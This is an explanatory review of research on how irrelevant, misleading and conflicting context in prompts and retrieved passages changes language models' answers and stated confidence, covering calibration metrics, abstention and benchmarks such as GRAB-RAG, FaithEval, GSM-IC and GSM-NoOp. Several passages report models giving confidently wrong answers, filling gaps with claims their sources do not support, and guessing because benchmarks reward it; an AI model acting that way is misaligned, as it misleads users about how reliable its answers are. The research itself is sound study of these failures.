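# Irrelevant distractor context and confidently wrong language model answers

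## Confidence, calibration and added context: the background

A distractor is text in a language model's input that does not help answer the question. Language models write one small piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it, so a distractor can change the answer even when the question stays the same.

In an invented example, a user asks a model how many rolls a bakery has left after it fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each and sells 5 rolls. The model multiplies 4 by 6, subtracts 5 and answers 19, with a stated confidence of 95%. If the user adds the irrelevant sentence "The shop next door sold 3 loaves that morning" before the question, the right answer is still 19, but a distracted model subtracts the 3 as well and answers 16, again at 95%. The user has little chance of catching the wrong answer, because the model's stated confidence is just as high as it was for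 the right one. How often real models fail like this depends partly on what one counts as their confidence and how one scores it.

### How added text reaches a model

A model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. This sequence, called the context, contains the instructions, reference documents, the question and any of the answer already generated. Markers can show where a user's message begins, but not which sentences are relevant to the question.

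In the bakery problem a person typed the extra sentence, but often software supplies the extra text through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches passages for a question and places them in the model's input before it answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, built the system that gave the method its name. They cut a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. A neural network called an encoder turned each chunk into a list of numbers, and an index stored the lists. A second encoder did the same for each question, and the system picked out the chunks whose lists best matched the question's. It then joined these chunks to the question and passed the result to a language model, which wrote the answer.

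The 2020 system paired each passage with the question separately and combined the resulting probabilities, giving more weight to better matches. Newer set-ups often put all the passages into one prompt. In *NOVA*, for example, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each model a question and three passages in random order, and asked for an answer with a confidence between 0% and 100%. Either way, the search returns the closest passages it can find, so the model receives passages even when nothing in the collection answers the question.

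A closed-book answer comes from memory, meaning the numerical parameters fixed by training. Passages can supply facts that were missing from the training data, and an operator can update those facts by swapping the documents. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the best system of Lewis and colleagues matched the reference answer 44.5% of the time, against 34.5% for a much larger closed-book model. A model given passages still draws on memory. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, their system still got 11.8% of questions right. An answer given with passages therefore mixes memory and supplied text, and its wording doesn't show how much came from each.

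Supplied text also changes a model's confidence. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict the probability that it could answer a given question. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the predicted probability was 18%. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. This rise is warranted because the article contains the answer, but a similar rise would be unwarranted if the passage did not contain it.

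### Four ways to read confidence

Token probabilities are the most direct measure of a model's confidence. The model assigns a probability to each token of its answer, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. This product tends to shrink as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead.

Verbal confidence is a probability or score that the model gives along with its answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) elicited it by prompting for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct". *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

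P(True) is the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true. To measure it, Kadavath and colleagues showed a model a question and the model's proposed answer, offered the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and recorded the probability of A. Without worked examples in the prompt, the values were near 50% and poorly calibrated. Adding a few examples improved calibration.

Agreement among samples measures confidence by drawing several answers to the same prompt. Self-consistency uses the share of answers that match the most frequent one, while semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and measures their spread. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) drew 16 answers per question in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that the scale is coarse because its precision depends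 on the number of samples. With four samples, the score can only move in steps of 25 percentage points.

Anyone can compute verbal confidence and agreement for any model, because both require only the text of its answers. Token probabilities and P(True) require the model's output probabilities, which companies that sell access to a model may withhold. A thread on OpenAI's user forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message saying that they are unavailable for reasoning models. Anthropic's developer documentation page *OpenAI SDK 相容性* lists the corresponding field as always empty. On Google's forum, a user complains in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that the feature worked with the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Research on token probabilities therefore relies heavily on open models, many of them with fewer than ten billion parameters,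 and its findings may not carry over to the models that most people use.

### Calibration and how to score it

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers with 80% confidence, about eighty of them should be right. Calibration applies to sets of answers, since a single answer is either right or wrong.

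Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, usually ten bins, and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence over the bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $\text{acc}$ is the share of those answers that are correct, and $\text{conf}$ is their mean confidence. A lower value is better, and 0 is perfect.

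The Brier score drops the bins and takes the squared distance between each confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Again lower is better. A wrong answer at 0.95 adds about 0.90 to the sum, a wrong answer at 0.5 only 0.25.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking:

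$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p^{+} > p^{-})$$

AUROC is the probability that $p^{+}$, the confidence of a randomly chosen correct answer, exceeds $p^{-}$, that of a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as a bet that the correct answer of such a pair has the higher confidence. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 means the correct answer always has the higher confidence.

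Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, while AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The two metrics can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose models A and B answer the same ten questions and each gets seven right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.7, so its ECE is a perfect 0 but its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. Model B gives its right answers 0.9 and its wrong answers 0.3, so its ECE is worse, at 0.16, but its AUROC is a perfect 1. If a distractor then makes two of each model's right answers wrong without changing any confidence, ECE rises to 0.20 for A and 0.22 for B, while AUROC stays at 0.5 for A and falls to 0.8 for B.

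| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, seven right | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Model B, seven right | 0.16 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Model A with the distractor, five right | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Model B with the distractor, five right | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

Before the distractor is added, Model A has a perfect ECE, but its confidence does not help identify its three errors. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) makes the same point with a classifier that labels ten samples "cat" at 0.7 confidence when seven are cats. Model B's confidence scores are somewhat off, which worsens its ECE, but a user who discarded every answer with confidence below 0.5 would keep only correct ones. The distractor then does the same damage to both models. Model A's AUROC does not show this damage because it was already at chance, so a study that tested Model A and reported only AUROC would find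 no harm.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, not their size. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) gives an example with two right answers at 0.9 and 0.5 and a wrong one at 0.1. AUROC is 1, and it stays 1 if all three scores shrink to less than one percent in the same order.

ECE is an average, so it can hide a few confidently wrong answers. *Beyond ECE* (2026) proves that a set of $N$ answers can contain a high-confidence error and still have an ECE below $1/N$.

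ECE also does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Kim and Kang held each answer fixed and measured its token probability after different preceding text, using five open models on four datasets. After the bare question, the mean probability was 0.149, and it was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 model-dataset combinations. After the full prompt that had produced the answer, the mean was 0.732, and it was above accuracy in all 20. Average ECE was nearly the same in the two conditions (0.309 and 0.308), while AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Adding a distractor also changes the text before the answer, so a resulting shift in token probability may partly reflect the wording of the prompt, as well as any change in how likely the answer is to be right.

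Retrieval gives less contrived examples of the split. Liu and colleagues measured verbal confidence in ordinary RAG and found an average ECE above 0.4 for all four models they tested. With one of their two search methods, the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an ECE of 0.205 on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, and 0.369 on Natural Questions. Although its ECE was far better on StrategyQA, its AUROC there was 0.485, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 0.688 on Natural Questions.

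The newest commercial models often have no published figure of either kind. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the technical reports of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration.

### Abstention

A model can also abstain, which means declining to answer, for example by saying that the context does not contain the answer. The abstention may be part of the text the model generates, or a separate program may withhold any answer whose confidence falls below a threshold. The program relies on confidence to rank the answers, so with Model A, which assigns 0.7 to every answer, it must keep all of them or none.

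Abstentions complicate scoring because they are neither right nor wrong, but a single-number score has to count them somehow. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Over all questions, the first has far fewer wrong answers (0.05% against 8%) and the second has far more right ones (72% against 4.95%). Plain accuracy counts an abstention as an error, while the rate of wrong answers counts it as a success. Neither score shows which model is better at choosing when to abstain, since the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

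An old approach from statistics is to report two numbers, coverage and risk. Coverage is the share of questions answered, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Researchers can then compare models at equal coverage.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that the large majority of benchmarks grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining, which makes guessing the best policy. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made many fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, answering raises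 the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 75%.

Abstentions are hard to include in a calibration score because they contain no answer to check. Zhou and colleagues leave refusals out of their scores. *I-CALM* (2026) makes the model give its best guess after each abstention, which shows whether the withheld answer would have been wrong. Zhou and colleagues also found that when every retrieved passage was irrelevant, models often refused questions they could answer from memory. A calibration score that leaves out refusals therefore covers a different set of questions with these distractors than without them.

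## Irrelevant, misleading and conflicting context are different problems

When every passage in a prompt is irrelevant, a model can refuse the question or answer it from memory, and researchers disagree about which is better. They disagree even more about passages that support a wrong answer. Papers often call all such text "noise", but a model that handles one kind well can fail badly on another.

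### One question, four kinds of added text

*DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses the question "When did the Titanic set sail?" as an example. A gold passage, which supports the correct answer, would state that the ship left Southampton on 10 April 1912. The table shows other passages the prompt might contain. The Queenstown passage is based on one of the paper's search results, and the others are hypothetical.

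| Kind of text | Example | Answer it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant passage | Sourdough rises more slowly than bread made with commercial yeast. | None |
| Related passage without the answer | On 11 April 1912 the Titanic dropped anchor at Queenstown, Ireland. | None |
| Misleading passage | The Titanic set sail from Southampton on 10 April 1902. | A wrong one |
| Conflicting context | One passage gives 10 April 1912 and another gives 10 April 1902. | Two different ones |

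Liu and colleagues distinguish three ways a passage can be related to a question without containing the answer. It can mention the right entity, as the Queenstown passage does. It can describe the right kind of event for a different entity, such as another ship's sailing. Or it can give general background, such as a history of ocean liners.

Misleading and conflicting context overlap. The passage that gives 1902 is misleading regardless of what the model learned in training, but if the model learned 1912, the passage also conflicts with its memory. A true passage can cause a conflict too, if the model's memory is wrong or out of date.

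### What a good model should do

The least disputed case is a gold passage accompanied by irrelevant text, which the model should ignore. Under the rule Liu and colleagues call Noise Invariance, the model's answer and confidence should stay about the same as they would be without the irrelevant passages. For example, a model that is 90% sure the answer is 10 April 1912 should still be about 90% sure when an irrelevant passage about sourdough is added to its context.

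Researchers disagree about what a model should do when it has no gold passage. Liu and colleagues propose a rule called Parametric Fallback, under which the model should disregard the passages and give its closed-book answer with its closed-book confidence. Other researchers want it to abstain. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) pairs each question with two contexts that differ only in the key information, and the model is expected to answer with one and abstain with the other. *Thomson* (2026) describes a similar task in the benchmark *FaithEval* (2024), where the model must answer "unknown" and not use prior knowledge. A model that is given only the Queenstown passage and correctly recalls 10 April 1912 would satisfy Parametric Fallback but fail the *FaithEval* task.

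Either behaviour can be right, depending on the user's purpose. Someone settling a quiz question would probably want the remembered date, while a university applicant could be harmed by an entry requirement remembered from an earlier year. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested two models on three-part questions, with reference material that covered only some of the parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 filled 71% of the gaps with claims the material did not support, and Llama 3.1 8B filled 90%. Adding a one-sentence instruction to answer only from the material and to say when it did not cover a part cut these rates to 0% and 6%. The pilot had only 30 cases, all written by one person, but the drop is large enough to show that an experiment's instructions can determine whether a model falls back on memory.

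Related passages raise the same dispute, but they may still help the model answer. The Queenstown passage does not give the sailing date, but it implies that the ship left no later than 11 April 1912. A model with a vague memory of the date could reasonably become more confident after reading it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, 2024) reports cases in which context improved accuracy without fully answering the question. It is therefore harder to call a rise in confidence an error when the passage is related than when it is irrelevant.

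For misleading passages, researchers have proposed three incompatible responses:

- Abstain. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, counts any answer as a failure, even a correct one, because the test is whether the model detects unreliable context.
- Follow the passage. *FaithEval* includes a task with counterfactual context, and *aiXamine* (2025) explains that the expected answer there is the one the context supports, even if it contradicts common sense.
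- Answer from memory. Liu and colleagues recommend this because the model cannot reliably tell whether the external evidence is true.

A model that reads the false passage and answers 1902 would pass the second test and fail the first. If it answered 1912 from memory, it would fail both, even though that answer is true. *Task Matters* (2025) concludes more generally that the same context can help or harm, depending on whether the task calls for an answer from the passage or from the model's memory.

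A model with no memory of the date cannot detect a false year in a fluent passage, so its confidence should match how often such passages are right. If 5% of them are wrong, its confidence should be about 95%, and it will be confidently wrong on that 5% but well calibrated overall. A test made up only of misleading passages would make even this model look badly overconfident. When Cattan and colleagues had experts label Google search results for 458 queries, only 5 cases involved misinformation. They had picked queries likely to produce disagreement, so the share in ordinary searches may differ.

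Conflicting context at least gives the model a visible reason for doubt. If two equally credible passages give different years and the model's training supports neither, it should not put more than about 50% on either one. Liu and colleagues propose that the model return to the answer and confidence it gives without the passages, or express high uncertainty. They concede that one of the passages may be right and the model's own answer out of date, and they describe the rule as a way to avoid overconfidence, not as the best way to find the true answer. In one of their examples, three passages name three different home planets for a character in *The Simpsons*. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose a wrong one with 80% confidence. After training on their rules, its confidence was 10%.

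*LIT-RAGBench* (2026) treats abstention as the expected response to contradictory sources. Claude Sonnet 4 detected every contradiction and abstained, while many other models relied on a single source. Cattan and colleagues argue that the response should depend on why the sources conflict. In their view, a model should present both sides of a dispute over opinions or research findings, prefer the newer source when the other is outdated, and disregard misinformation. When the answers are compatible, such as two meanings of an abbreviation, it should combine them.

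A single dataset can have two scoring rules. According to *aiXamine*, a model given the inconsistent documents in *FaithEval* should report the conflict. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) instead treats *FaithEval* as conflicting evidence with a single correct answer, which the model should find by ignoring the misinformation.

### How the published schemes line up

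Liu and colleagues sort passages into four categories, and Setiawan's GRAB-RAG benchmark has four conditions with five passages each. The categories do not match the conditions one to one.

| Kind of context | Liu and colleagues | GRAB-RAG | *FaithEval* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold passages only | Gold | Supportive: five gold | None |
| Gold with related passages | Gold plus relevant | Degraded: three gold, two related | None |
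| Irrelevant passages | Irrelevant | None | None |
| Related passages without the answer | Relevant | Missing: five related | Unanswerable |
| Misleading passage | Counterfactual | Misleading: one misleading, four related | Counterfactual |
| Passages that support different answers | Gold plus counterfactual | None | Inconsistent |

Several of these names are easy to misread. In Liu and colleagues' scheme, a "relevant" passage does not contain the answer. In GRAB-RAG, "missing" means that the evidence is missing. The model still receives five passages that a search engine ranked highly for the question, so GRAB-RAG has no condition with off-topic passages. In their main test of counterfactual text, Liu and colleagues put two misleading passages beside a gold one, so the results apply to conflicting context, not to misleading text alone.

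Other schemes use finer categories. *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* (2024) lists seven types of noise, including misspellings and stray web links. It uses "noise" for both off-topic text, which it classes as beneficial, and counterfactual text, which it classes as harmful.

### "Distractor" can also mean a wrong answer option

In multiple-choice tests, a distractor is a wrong option listed beside the right one. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) uses the word this way. Chhikara asked six models each of 4,326 short factual questions from SimpleQA twice, first on its own and then with the correct answer and three plausible wrong ones in random order.

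The options raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 35% to 73% and lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.450 to 0.037. They raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 5% to 44% and lowered its ECE from 0.810 to 0.361.

These gains do not mean that irrelevant or misleading text improves calibration. The added text contained the correct answer, so the model only had to recognise it, and blind guessing would have scored 25%. Higher accuracy can also reduce ECE with no change in confidence. A model that always states 75% confidence is overconfident by 40 points when 35% of its answers are right, but by 2 points when 73% are. To isolate the effect of the wrong options, the experiment would have needed a condition that left out the correct answer.

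GPT-4o was more robust to the options than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, measured by the share of right answers each model lost. GPT-4o lost 137 of roughly 1,520, or 9%, while GPT-4o-mini lost 109 of roughly 366, or 30%. Chhikara nevertheless concludes that larger models are more prone to distraction. Among the answers that the options changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong, 8% went from right to wrong for GPT-4o and 6% for GPT-4o-mini, but these percentages don't account for how many right answers each model had to lose.

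### The same questions with missing and misleading evidence

GRAB-RAG, published in August 2026, is the cleanest test of whether the kinds of context differ, because it changes the passages while keeping the questions the same. Setiawan used 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from multiple passages. The models were Phi-4-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have 3.8 to 8 billion parameters.

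A program made each misleading passage by replacing the answer in a gold passage with something of the same type, such as another person. It shifted years by 10, 20 or 30. In a passage about the Indian president who took office in July 2017, it replaced Ram Nath Kovind with Jaime Jarrín. The program also replaced repeated mentions and checked that the original answer no longer appeared. Some questions allowed no clean swap, so the comparison used 202 questions from Natural Questions and 330 from HotpotQA.

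The simplest prompt instructed the model to use only the provided context and required an output format with a choice between "answer" and "abstain", but it included no advice about when to abstain. The table shows how often each model answered under this prompt, and how many of its answers with misleading context repeated the planted entity.

| Model and dataset | Answered, evidence missing | Answered, one misleading passage | Share of those answers repeating the planted entity |
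|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Natural Questions | 3.0% | 82.7% | 67.7% |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 0.0% | 79.2% | 67.5% |
| Phi, Natural Questions | 26.7% | 81.7% | 65.5% |
| Llama, HotpotQA | 3.6% | 47.0% | 43.9% |
| Qwen, HotpotQA | 0.6% | 27.9% | 54.3% |
| Phi, HotpotQA | 3.0% | 30.9% | 41.2% |

Replacing one related passage with a misleading one raised Llama's answer rate on Natural Questions by almost 80 percentage points. Explicit abstention prompts and checks against a closed-book answer narrowed such gaps, but models still answered more often with misleading context than with missing evidence in all 30 combinations of model, dataset and method. Across these combinations, 59.6% of the 2,350 answers given with misleading context repeated the planted entity, 36.2% were wrong in another way and 4.3% were correct.

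Setiawan attributes the gap to models checking whether the context contains an answer, but not whether that answer is true. They abstain when the context lacks an answer, but a misleading passage supplies one. Answer rates are lower on HotpotQA, possibly because a swapped name can break the chain of facts between passages and so give the model a clue that something is wrong.

GRAB-RAG is strong evidence that missing and misleading context have different effects, but it is less clear that the models failed by answering. The prompt told them to rely on the context, and no other passage contradicted the planted answer. Their memory was little help, since they answered only 12% of these questions correctly without passages. A careful human reader with the same instructions and no outside knowledge might also have answered.

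The benchmark's calibration scores provide little evidence about overconfidence. Setiawan counted abstaining as correct when evidence was missing or context was misleading, and the models often stated low confidence when they abstained. This underconfidence raised average ECE to 0.784 when evidence was missing, even though the models nearly always abstained. The figure for misleading context, 0.843, combines correct abstentions with wrong answers, so it does not show how confident the models were in the planted entity.

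Another limitation is that the swaps are artificial. Setiawan audited 200 of them and judged 13% to be broken, including one that replaced the Dutch Empire with the Samuel Adams Brewery. Excluding the broken swaps made the models answer slightly more often, so they probably did not cause the effect. The quality of the false evidence can still matter a great deal. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two experiments. In one, which used swapped entities, models kept to their memory 47% of the time. In the other, which used fluent counter-evidence, they followed the context 96% of the time.

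GRAB-RAG tested no large commercial models, so its rates may not apply to them. Plausible falsehoods can still mislead these models. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a test in which highly plausible contradictory context cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7% on tasks that called for the model's own knowledge.

### Why pooled results cannot isolate irrelevant text

Suppose a study gave Llama the Natural Questions prompts from GRAB-RAG, half with missing evidence and half with a misleading passage, and reported one result for "noisy context". The answer rate would be about 43%, which would not be close to the rate for either half. If only one prompt in ten contained a misleading passage, the rate would be 11%, and most of those answers would come from the prompts with misleading passages. A reader could easily attribute the effect to unhelpful text in general when false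 text caused most of it.

Averages can also hide opposite effects. *The Power of Noise* (2024) found that adding random documents to a gold one did not reduce accuracy, although the researchers had expected it to. *RbFT* (2025) tested three kinds of defective document, separately and mixed together, and found that counterfactual ones did the most harm. Liu and colleagues also found different effects on confidence, which rose when they added irrelevant passages to a gold one but stayed about level when they added misleading passages.

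Some papers describe these kinds of context together but test them separately. *Injecting External Knowledge into the Reasoning Process Enhances Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) groups "irrelevant or even misleading" passages in one category, then tests random and counterfactual passages separately. An ordinary search can return gold, related and misleading passages together, so we cannot tell how much irrelevant text contributed to the high calibration errors that Liu and colleagues measured with real search results. Measuring its contribution requires an experiment that keeps the question and any gold passage fixed and adds only text with no bearing on the answer.

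## Irrelevant sentences in math word problems

Math word problems make it easy to test how irrelevant context affects a model's answers. A researcher takes problems with known answers, adds a sentence to each that leaves the answer unchanged, and counts how many of the model's right answers become wrong. Most benchmarks of this kind start from GSM8K, a set of nearly 8,800 grade-school problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

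Five studies published between 2023 and 2025 added irrelevant sentences to math word problems in different ways, and none recorded the models' confidence. GSM-IC, GSM-NoOp and IGC-MWP measured only accuracy. GSM-DC also scored the solution steps, and CatAttack also measured response length. The results show how often a distractor leads to a wrong answer, but not how confident the models were in those answers.

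### GSM-IC: one inserted sentence

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GSM-IC, a dataset built from 100 GSM8K problems. In one problem, Jeanne has 5 tickets and wants to ride a Ferris wheel that costs 5 tickets and two other rides that cost 4 each, so she must buy 8 more. Just before the question, the researchers inserted an irrelevant sentence, such as one stating how many kilometres Jeanne's neighbour rides to the bus station every day.

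They generated the sentences from templates and varied three factors. The topic could be close to that of the problem, like the neighbour's ride, or far from it, like a shoe size. The person could be connected to someone in the problem (Jeanne's neighbour) or not (Ada or Tom). The number could be within a factor of ten of a number in the problem or its solution, or well outside that range. Combining these options gave 58,052 problems. The researchers checked by hand that the sentences were acceptable English and did not change the answers, then tested models on a sample of 4,000 problems.

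The models were code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, two OpenAI models of the GPT-3 generation, so the results are dated. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt contains a worked example and the model writes out its steps.

| Inserted sentence | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0 | 80.0 |
| All kinds together | 72.4 | 68.4 |
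| On topic | 63.1 | 63.3 |
| Off topic | 80.7 | 72.9 |
| Person linked to the problem | 68.3 | 68.7 |
| Unconnected person | 76.6 | 68.1 |
| Number of similar size | 70.2 | 67.2 |
| Number of different size | 74.6 | 69.6 |

Topic mattered most for both models. A familiar name lowered code-davinci-002's score by about 8 points but made almost no difference to text-davinci-003's. The size of the number had a small effect on both.

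Only some of the errors came from using the irrelevant number. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months and wants to know what she will spend in a year. The right answer is $48. The added sentence says that Maria's neighbour buys her shampoo and moisturizer every 10 months. With one prompting method, the model used 10 months as the interval between Maria's soap purchases and eventually arrived at $960. With chain-of-thought prompting, it repeated the irrelevant sentence in its solution but did not calculate with the 10. It multiplied $8 by 12, as if she bought soap every month.

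The models were less reliable on individual problems than their average accuracy suggests. Code-davinci-002 answered 72.4% of the modified problems correctly, but it got every tested version right for only 6 of the 100 original problems. Least-to-most prompting, which has the model split the problem into smaller questions first, raised the two figures to 77.5% and 18. The stricter score depends heavily on the number of versions, since one mistake among the roughly 40 versions in the sample was enough to fail a problem. When Shi and colleagues counted only the versions with off-topic sentences, code-davinci-002 with chain-of-thought prompting got every version right for 33% of the problems. The average is more useful for a user who asks a question once, while the stricter score is better for judging whether a model has a dependable method for that problem.

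Shi and colleagues' choice of problems probably exaggerates the drop. They kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved. Code-davinci-002 solved 95% of these before the irrelevant sentences were added, compared with 60.3% of a broader set of GSM8K problems. Some of its correct answers were probably lucky, and any rewording might have made them wrong. A control group with harmless rewordings would have shown how much of the drop came from the irrelevant content. Taking the most frequent of 20 sampled answers recovered part of the loss, as did telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information.

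### GSM-NoOp and the problem of ambiguous clauses

On-topic sentences did the most harm in GSM-IC, and the next benchmark, GSM-NoOp, added only clauses that look relevant but require no operation. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with replaceable names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. They made GSM-NoOp by adding a clause of this kind to each template. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

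| Model | Without the clause | With the clause | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% | 62.7 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 88.3% | 30.0% | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 31.8 |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% | 28.5 |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | 15.3 |

The paper reports a drop of up to 65%, based on comparing Phi-3-mini's score on problems with irrelevant sentences to its score of 83.7% on the original GSM8K. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. The smallest drop in the table was for o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering.

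Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models match patterns from their training data rather than reason formally. They noticed, for instance, that models often treated any mention of a discount as a multiplication. Irrelevant clauses still caused errors in Llama3-8B when the prompt contained eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause. However, some models with lower scores on the ordinary problems improved a great deal with the same examples.

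One objection is that a reasonable reader could treat some of the clauses as relevant. For example, one problem asks how much more 10 loaves of sourdough cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer is $60, the difference in the purchase price, but both o1 models subtracted the donated items first and answered $39. A human might well do the same, because people seldom attach a condition to a question unless it affects the answer. The objection does not apply to the kiwis, because small kiwis still count. Nor does it apply to a question about what Liam should pay now for school supplies, which mentions that, with inflation, prices were 10% lower the year before. The question gives current prices, but o1-preview reduced them by 10%.

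Mirzadeh and colleagues have not answered this objection. A later version of their paper replies to Ivanova and colleagues, who argued that several of its results were not statistically significant, but that dispute is about how to model variation in scores. It has little bearing on GSM-NoOp, where a drop like GPT-4o's is far too large to be due to chance.

Outsiders cannot count the ambiguous clauses, because the GSM-NoOp data are not public. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, therefore rebuilt the dataset through automatic generation and human review. They also made a control set whose added clauses have the same numbers and length but are neutral descriptions. These clauses reduced Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy less, so extra numbers and length cannot explain the whole drop. The most damaging clauses sound like an instruction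 to calculate something. That fits the objection and the charge of pattern matching equally well, and giving the same problems to people would distinguish between them more directly.

Qu and Gomes also traced the failure inside Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. They found that the model represents a problem in four stages. By layer 22 it has dropped story details such as names, and by layer 36 it has formed a plan of operations. The numbers enter the plan at layer 40, and the result is ready by the last layer. The distracting clauses corrupted the plan. In the kiwi problem, this would mean the model planned a subtraction before it filled in the 5.

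To test this, they identified attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) whose output worked against the wrong plan. Strengthening these heads by a single factor corrected 51% of the failures. Switching them off made accuracy fall sharply on problems the model normally solves, which suggests that the heads normally help the model plan and that the distractor overwhelms them.

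### GSM-DC: distractors generated from a graph

Ambiguity is much less of a problem when a program defines which facts matter. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated their GSM-DC problems this way. In a simple example, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets. The Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and the Arts Campus has four times as many Meat Markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. The question asks for the number of Meat Markets. Generating such a problem takes three steps:

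1. The program draws a graph in which each point is a quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. The arrows never form a loop. The program then sorts the quantities so that each comes after the ones it depends on, and reads off the path to the answer. The number of operations on this path is the reasoning depth.
2. It adds a chosen number of distractor quantities outside the path. A distractor may depend on quantities in the path, but nothing in the path may depend on a distractor. The Arts Campus could have as many seafood shops as all the other shops mentioned put together, for instance, and the number of Meat Markets would stay the same.
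3. It turns every relation into a sentence from a template and shuffles the distractors in among the relevant sentences.

The arithmetic is modulo 5, meaning only the remainder after division by 5 counts, which keeps the numbers small. Four times 4 is 16, which leaves a remainder of 1, so the expected answer is 1.

Because the program has the correct path, it can score the reasoning separately from the arithmetic. Path accuracy requires a solution to include every necessary dependency and no unnecessary quantity. Step accuracy also requires every equation to be right. A solution that rightly chose to multiply 4 by 4 but gave the result as 2 would pass on path accuracy and fail on step accuracy. A third score checks only the final answer.

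Yang, Huang and colleagues tested six models on problems of two to five steps with 1 to 15 distractors, using 100 problems for each combination. Accuracy fell as the number of distractors grew, and it fell faster on longer problems. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with 15, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%.

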